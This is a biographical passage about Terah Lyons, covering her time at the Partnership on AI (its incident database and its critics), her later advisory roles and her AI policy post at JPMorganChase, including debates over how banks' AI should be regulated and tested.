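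Each incident has a number, which links all the reports about it. Incident 3, for example, began with 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. McGregor imagined a social network about to add automatic translation. Its risk officer could search for "translate" and find a report of a user whom police had arrested after software translated "good morning" as "attack them". The company could then decide to label its translations clearly as machine-made.

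At first the incidents had no titles, partly because companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree on them. McGregor wrote that PAI's mixed membership made it hard to issue "prescriptive norms", and gave an example from 2018. Google had announced a dataset and competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, and a PAI Working Group considered endorsing them. Members disagreed about whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people at all, so PAI did not endorse them. McGregor considered such disputes PAI's great weakness but also its greatest asset, because they forced opponents to listen to each other. The database avoided the problem by collecting reports and leaving others to judge them.

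The database comes closer than PAI's other outputs to Lyons's hope of helping the public hold technologists accountable. But its information came from published reports, so it did not require PAI's members to reveal anything new.

An independent nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. Its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Stanford's annual AI Index takes its incident counts from the database (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). Booth (2026) used the database to report in TIME that incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024.

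A rising count shows that more incidents are being reported and researched, and is only indirect evidence of more harm. Atherton, who works on the AI Incident Database, warns that clusters of new entries partly reflect what its editors chose to research. In mid-2026, for example, Atherton searched back through local news from Kosovo and added a group of older cases. According to the database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, much of the early data came from employees of PAI's Partners, which helps explain why Google, Facebook and other large companies appeared so often.

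McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits the database with helping to lay the foundations of the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. McGregor also acknowledges that companies know the most about their own failures but rarely share them, because a written account of harm could help someone sue, and that governments have not filled the gap.

### Ochigame and "ethical AI"

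In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions on their products. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member organisation.

A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argued that companies accept the first two approaches but resist the third, and that talk about bias and fairness helps them by making a product look fixable. For example, several cities had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, while Microsoft had lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

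Ochigame's evidence about PAI concerned Senate Bill 10. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated risk assessment as a technical problem that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, complained in a private message that "they water down stuff we try to say". A colleague wrote that no nonprofit had any power in PAI. The group urged Ito to leave PAI, but the lab stayed.

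These messages are good evidence that some members felt ignored, but weaker evidence of how PAI made decisions. The claim about power is overstated, since nonprofits held half the seats on the board and Google had failed to get its endorsement. Ochigame also makes the published report sound milder than it was. The article quotes the report's caution about detention without an individual hearing and calls this a "meek concession", but omits the report's advice to avoid the tools unless they met the requirements.

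Ochigame's better point is that PAI's major companies did not sell pretrial risk assessment tools, so PAI could criticize the tools without hurting those companies' business. The companies did sell facial recognition, so if commercial interests limited what PAI could say, the limits should be easier to see in what it said about that technology.

The article also challenged PAI's assurance that it was not a lobbying organisation. PAI's staff had told members that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame conceded that this might not legally count as lobbying, but it was still an attempt to influence policy. The companies that funded PAI stood to benefit if its advice favoured technical fixes over bans. The article includes no reply from PAI.

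### Access Now's resignation

PAI published an educational resource on facial recognition in 2020, but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. On 13 October that year, the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from PAI, about a year after joining.

Its letter cited civil society's "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Access Now had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members disagreed so deeply that PAI's publications were of little use to an organisation with firm views. It wanted human rights impact assessments and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never support such positions.

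Part of this disagreement existed from the start. When Access Now joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. PAI could not impose such safeguards on anyone. The complaint about companies' behaviour is more serious because changing industry practice was one of PAI's own aims.

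Lyons responded to Access Now's criticism in an interview for VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. She said that changing industry practice "takes a lot of time", and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She expected more results over the following year, and said membership had already influenced some companies' choices.

Her main example was that Facebook and Microsoft took part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. This is weak evidence because Facebook helped launch the contest, which did not require either company to give up anything profitable. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check whether those companies had changed.

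On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance". It could still supply evidence and bring opposing sides together. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology, as well as the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported efforts to ban it.

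PAI's silence is what one would expect if Ochigame's argument is right, but also what one would expect from any body that needs agreement between such members, even without pressure from a company. The silence therefore does not show which explanation is right, though the result was the same for an organisation seeking a ban.

### Departure

PAI announced on 16 December 2020 that Lyons would leave on 31 January 2021, so accounts that end her tenure in 2020 are slightly wrong. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair on Executive Director Transition* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020), Lyons said she was stepping down "to pursue a new opportunity and to take time for personal commitments", without naming the opportunity. Neither her message nor Horvitz's mentioned Access Now or other critics, and the timing alone is not enough to connect the criticism with her decision.

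Eric Horvitz, the board chair, credited her with "directing and overseeing" many projects. He singled out the work on risk assessment, documentation, incidents and manipulated media, as well as a framework for workers' wellbeing and an initiative on sharing the economic gains from AI. Lyons wrote that PAI had grown from an experiment into "a lasting institution". It was still operating in 2024, when it reported 126 Partners in 16 countries, up from 53 Partners when she started.

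Rebecca Finlay, a PAI board member and vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, became acting executive director while the board searched for a permanent successor. The board named her chief executive on 26 October 2021.

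## Advisory posts, JPMorganChase and recognition, 2021–2026

For the three years after Lyons left PAI in January 2021, her biographies list only fellowships and advisory roles, and they seldom give dates.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Lyons's best-documented work from 2021 began while she was still at PAI, as one of 17 members of the second panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a Stanford project that plans to convene a panel of experts every five years for at least a century. Its founder, Eric Horvitz, also chaired PAI's board. The second panel started work in the autumn of 2020 under Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Most of the other members were academics, and a few worked for companies such as Google and LinkedIn. The panel's report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), lists an affiliation for every member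 except Lyons.

The second panel looked at AI's effects worldwide, whereas the first had concentrated on North American cities. It paid particular attention to decisions that matter greatly to individuals, such as loan approvals, criminal sentencing and healthcare. It drew partly on a workshop about predicting human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The workshop's organisers were concerned that the data behind such predictions may leave out the social circumstances that shape what people do.

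The panel concluded that AI had reached a turning point, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Advances in language processing, computer vision and pattern recognition had brought AI into daily life, from film recommendations to medical diagnosis. This made it more urgent to address algorithmic discrimination and the use of AI to deceive people, and computer scientists would need help from social scientists and lawyers. ChatGPT came out fourteen months later, so the panel was describing an earlier turning point than the one most people noticed.

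The conclusion about social scientists and lawyers is close to what Lyons told Congress in 2018. But the 17 members share authorship of the whole report, so there is no way to tell which parts were hers.

### Stanford, Washington and venture capital

AI100 also led to the AI Index, Stanford's annual report of data on AI research, performance, investment and policy. Lyons was on its steering committee by 2022.

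Stanford HAI's biography lists her as a "network affiliate" of the institute, while other biographies call her a fellow or an affiliate fellow. None of them describes her teaching or doing research there.

She also advised the Administrative Conference of the United States on how federal agencies use AI, a subject she knew from OSTP. The conference is a small independent agency that studies how the rest of the government makes decisions and recommends better procedures. A 2025 event biography from MIT Technology Review still lists this role and the AI Index seat, more than a year after she joined JPMorganChase. There is no evidence that she advised on agencies' use of AI to supervise banks, where she could have a conflict of interest.

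Lyons was an executive fellow and later a board member at the Tech Talent Project, a nonprofit that helps governments recruit people with technical skills. The work followed a recommendation in the October 2016 White House report.

By 2023 she was also in residence at Zetta Venture Partners, which invests in young AI companies. Zetta calls her an advisor in residence, but her title in most other biographies is executive in residence. She worked with founders applying AI to climate science, materials science and synthetic biology, according to a speaker biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance.

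Her last post before the bank, or one of her last, was senior adviser on AI and geopolitics at Albright Stonebridge Group. The consulting firm, co-founded by former secretary of state Madeleine Albright, helps companies deal with foreign governments. Hedgebrook, a residency for women writers on whose board Lyons has served, says she advised companies, universities, governments and tribal nations. It names no clients, which is normal in consulting but makes this part of her career almost impossible to assess.

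### The JPMorganChase post

Lyons joined JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States, in January 2024 as a managing director and global head of AI policy. According to MIT Technology Review's biography, she directs the bank's strategy and positions on AI policy and its dealings with others on the subject. She sits on the management teams of Global Government Relations and the Chief Data & Analytics Office, which runs the bank's data and AI strategy.

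The arrangement is practical because someone with a seat in both departments can tell the people building a system what a new rule will require, and tell regulators how the bank's systems work. Lyons also represents different interests than she did at PAI, where she had to keep both companies and their critics as members. She speaks for one company at JPMorganChase, so it is reasonable to read her statements on regulation as the bank's position, whatever she thinks privately.

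In June 2024 her title covered only AI policy, but by late 2025 she was global head of AI and data policy. The two subjects overlap a good deal, because rules on what customer data a bank may use also limit the AI systems it can build. It is unclear exactly when her title changed or how much new work came with it. *Our Team*, a page on the website of JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics, still listed her under the wider title in August 2026, and also as a contributing expert.

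By then the bank had announced that Teresa Heitsenrether, the head of the data and analytics office, would retire at the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Chief Teresa Heitsenrether Plans Year-End Retirement* (2026). Scot Baldry, the chief technology officer, will add her title and duties to his own but will not join the bank's 12-person operating committee, where she has a seat. Lyons had earlier pointed to that committee's direct oversight as a sign of how much AI mattered to the bank. By that measure the office is losing some standing, although the committee can still oversee AI without the office's head as a member.

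### Her position on rules for banks

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which US regulators look for threats to the financial system, first named AI as a potential vulnerability in its 2023 annual report. In June 2024 it held a two-day conference on the subject with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen warned the conference that AI models can be too complex or opaque to understand, that firms may manage the risks badly, and that many firms may come to rely on the same data and models.

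The Brookings Institution's summary of the conference, *AI and financial stability*, reports that Lyons said companies needed "clarified guidance from regulators, supervisors, and other authorities" on how to implement AI responsibly. Banks already had rules to follow, and Yellen mentioned existing guidance on the risks of using models and outside suppliers. But regulators wrote the main US guidance on models in 2011, long before banks had chatbots. A bank that cannot tell how its supervisor will apply such guidance may hold back a useful system, or release one that the supervisor later objects to. The clarity Lyons asked for is compatible with either strict or lenient rules.

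She gave a fuller account in late 2025, in an interview for the Financial Services Forum's newsletter. The Forum lobbies for eight of the largest US banks, including JPMorganChase. More than 200,000 of JPMorganChase's employees then had access to LLM Suite, its in-house generative AI platform. Lyons said that staff used such tools to condense long documents and prepare for client meetings, and that call-centre agents used AI to find answers while customers were on the line. The bank estimated that half its employees were active users.

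According to Lyons, every use of AI at the bank goes through "a rigorous review process". For high-risk uses such as credit decisions, the bank relies on its own tightly constrained models, in which "every action is transparent and traceable". These uses warrant tighter control because a wrongly refused mortgage seriously harms an applicant who cannot see how the model works, whereas an employee can correct a chatbot's mistake in a draft memo. US law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which is hard to do honestly when nobody can interpret the model.

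But it does not make the decision fair. A bank might trace a refusal to the applicant's postcode, and the postcode might be a proxy for race, a problem PAI had found in risk assessment tools. PAI's requirements for those tools included outside access to the design and training data, and published audits. Lyons proposed neither for credit models. A short newsletter interview would not be expected to cover a full audit policy, but she also did not say what the bank's reviewers look for or how often they turn a project down. People outside the bank and its supervisors therefore cannot check how rigorous the reviews are.

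Lyons called for "clear guardrails" but did not specify them, and said that the bank recognised and followed existing rules. She wanted to avoid "a fragmented framework that could hinder innovation", and supported a "pro-innovation policy approach" that leaves the private sector free to advance the technology. Like the White House report of October 2016, she preferred to build on existing rules.

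In American debates, complaints about fragmentation are usually about states passing different laws. Some participants at the 2024 conference wanted regulation to move from the states to the federal government, but Brookings does not name Lyons as one of them. In the interview she did not say whether she meant fragmentation among states, countries or regulators, so the interview does not show that she was calling for Congress to override state laws.

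Over eighteen months, her emphasis had shifted from what regulators should explain to what they should allow. This was probably due in part to her audience, since in 2024 she was addressing a government conference about risk and in 2025 the readers of a bank lobby's newsletter.

### The case for outside testing

Lisa Rice, the head of the National Fair Housing Alliance, wanted much more from regulators. Rice argued at the 2024 conference that AI can detect race and gender faster than people can, and that such systems were already discriminating and shutting people out of the housing and financial markets. Rice therefore wanted regulation to require substantial testing before anyone releases a system. Rice proposed that a team of trusted institutions examine the models, attack them to expose faults, look for bias, and see whether constraints could make them fairer from the start.

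The important difference from the process Lyons described is who does the checking. A bank that reviews its own lending model has a commercial interest in approving it. Rejected applicants can rarely catch what the bank misses, because each sees only one refusal, and discrimination usually shows up only when many applications are compared. This is a good reason to give someone outside the bank access to the model and its results. Bank supervisors already have some access, but they work largely in private, so the public learns little of what they find.

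Outside testing would delay improvements, including ones that make lending fairer, and it would have to continue after release because models and borrowers change. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings suggested at the conference that leaving people in charge of financial decisions may itself defeat the aim of reducing discrimination. Testers should therefore compare a model with the loan officers it replaces, and they would need data on both.

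Rice's proposal makes most sense for the systems Lyons classed as high-risk. The bank's existing safeguards would also make independent testing more practical, because a constrained, traceable credit model is much easier for an outsider to test than a general chatbot. Lyons was listed as a speaker at the alliance's 2025 AI symposium, which suggests the two organisations were at least in contact.

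Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, raised a problem that internal review and Rice's testing might not catch. If many firms rely on the same data and a few algorithms, they will all act the same way at once, which makes a falling market fall further. Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Disagree on Financial AI Use* (2024) also reports her warning that AI will ignore rare events even more than people did before the 2008 crisis. Each system could pass its own bank's review and still add to the danger. Only someone who can see across many banks could notice this, which is a reason to want more than guidance from regulators. Allen thought the stakes in some places might be high enough to need rules that "just say no".

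### The bank's other statements on AI

JPMorganChase has made other statements about AI risks and rules, though nothing connects them to Lyons personally. In February 2026 it sent its AI suppliers a letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*. The bank wrote that legislators in several markets were passing AI laws, and that suppliers must make sure their systems met key requirements because it relied on this to meet its own obligations. This gives some support to the complaint about fragmentation, since somebody has to keep track of all those laws. It also suggests that a very large bank can hand much of that work to its suppliers. A small lender with less bargaining power probably has more reason to complain.

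According to *AI won't stay in its risk category* (Raman Jones, 2026), the bank also listed AI as a separate risk factor for the first time in its annual filing to investors. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is only weak evidence that the bank had become more worried.

Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, has been more outspoken. In July 2026 he described access to Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic, as "giving ballistic missiles to individuals". The same month he began inviting other companies into a coalition on AI risks. By August it had more than 40 members, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026). The members came from banking, energy, telecommunications and other industries, and hoped to agree on what safeguards AI needs and to coordinate with federal regulators.

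Dimon's alarm is consistent with the "pro-innovation" approach Lyons supported, because a bank benefits both from tight control of models that criminals could use against it and from freedom to use AI in its own business. Like PAI, the coalition brings companies together on shared safeguards, but its members reported so far are all companies. Almazora mentions no role for Lyons, though the subject is within her remit. Almazora also reports that JPMorganChase has nearly 1,000 AI uses in operation, which suggests how much work it takes to review them all.

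### Recognition

In 2019 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, named Lyons one of its "Remarkable Women Leaders in Technology", according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's speaker biography. There is no confirmation from UNESCO, so the exact name of the honour and the reason for it are uncertain.

The evidence for her other honours comes from the people who gave them. Mia Dand, who runs the research firm Lighthouse3, included Lyons in her 2018 list of 100 women working on AI ethics. Dand accepted nominations from anyone, including the women themselves, and chose people who focused on AI ethics and actively promoted it.

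The list grew into an organisation, Women in AI Ethics, which later placed Lyons in its Hall of Fame for "exceptional contributions" to AI ethics and diversity. Its *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) shows 40 members, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, and Deborah Raji, who worked on PAI's documentation project. Accounts of Lyons's career date her entry to 2021. The report gives no year, but the date is plausible because Women in AI Ethics (2021) announced that it would highlight more Hall of Fame members at its summit that December. Dand founded both the list and the organisation, so the two honours are best counted as one endorsement, made before Lyons joined JPMorganChase.
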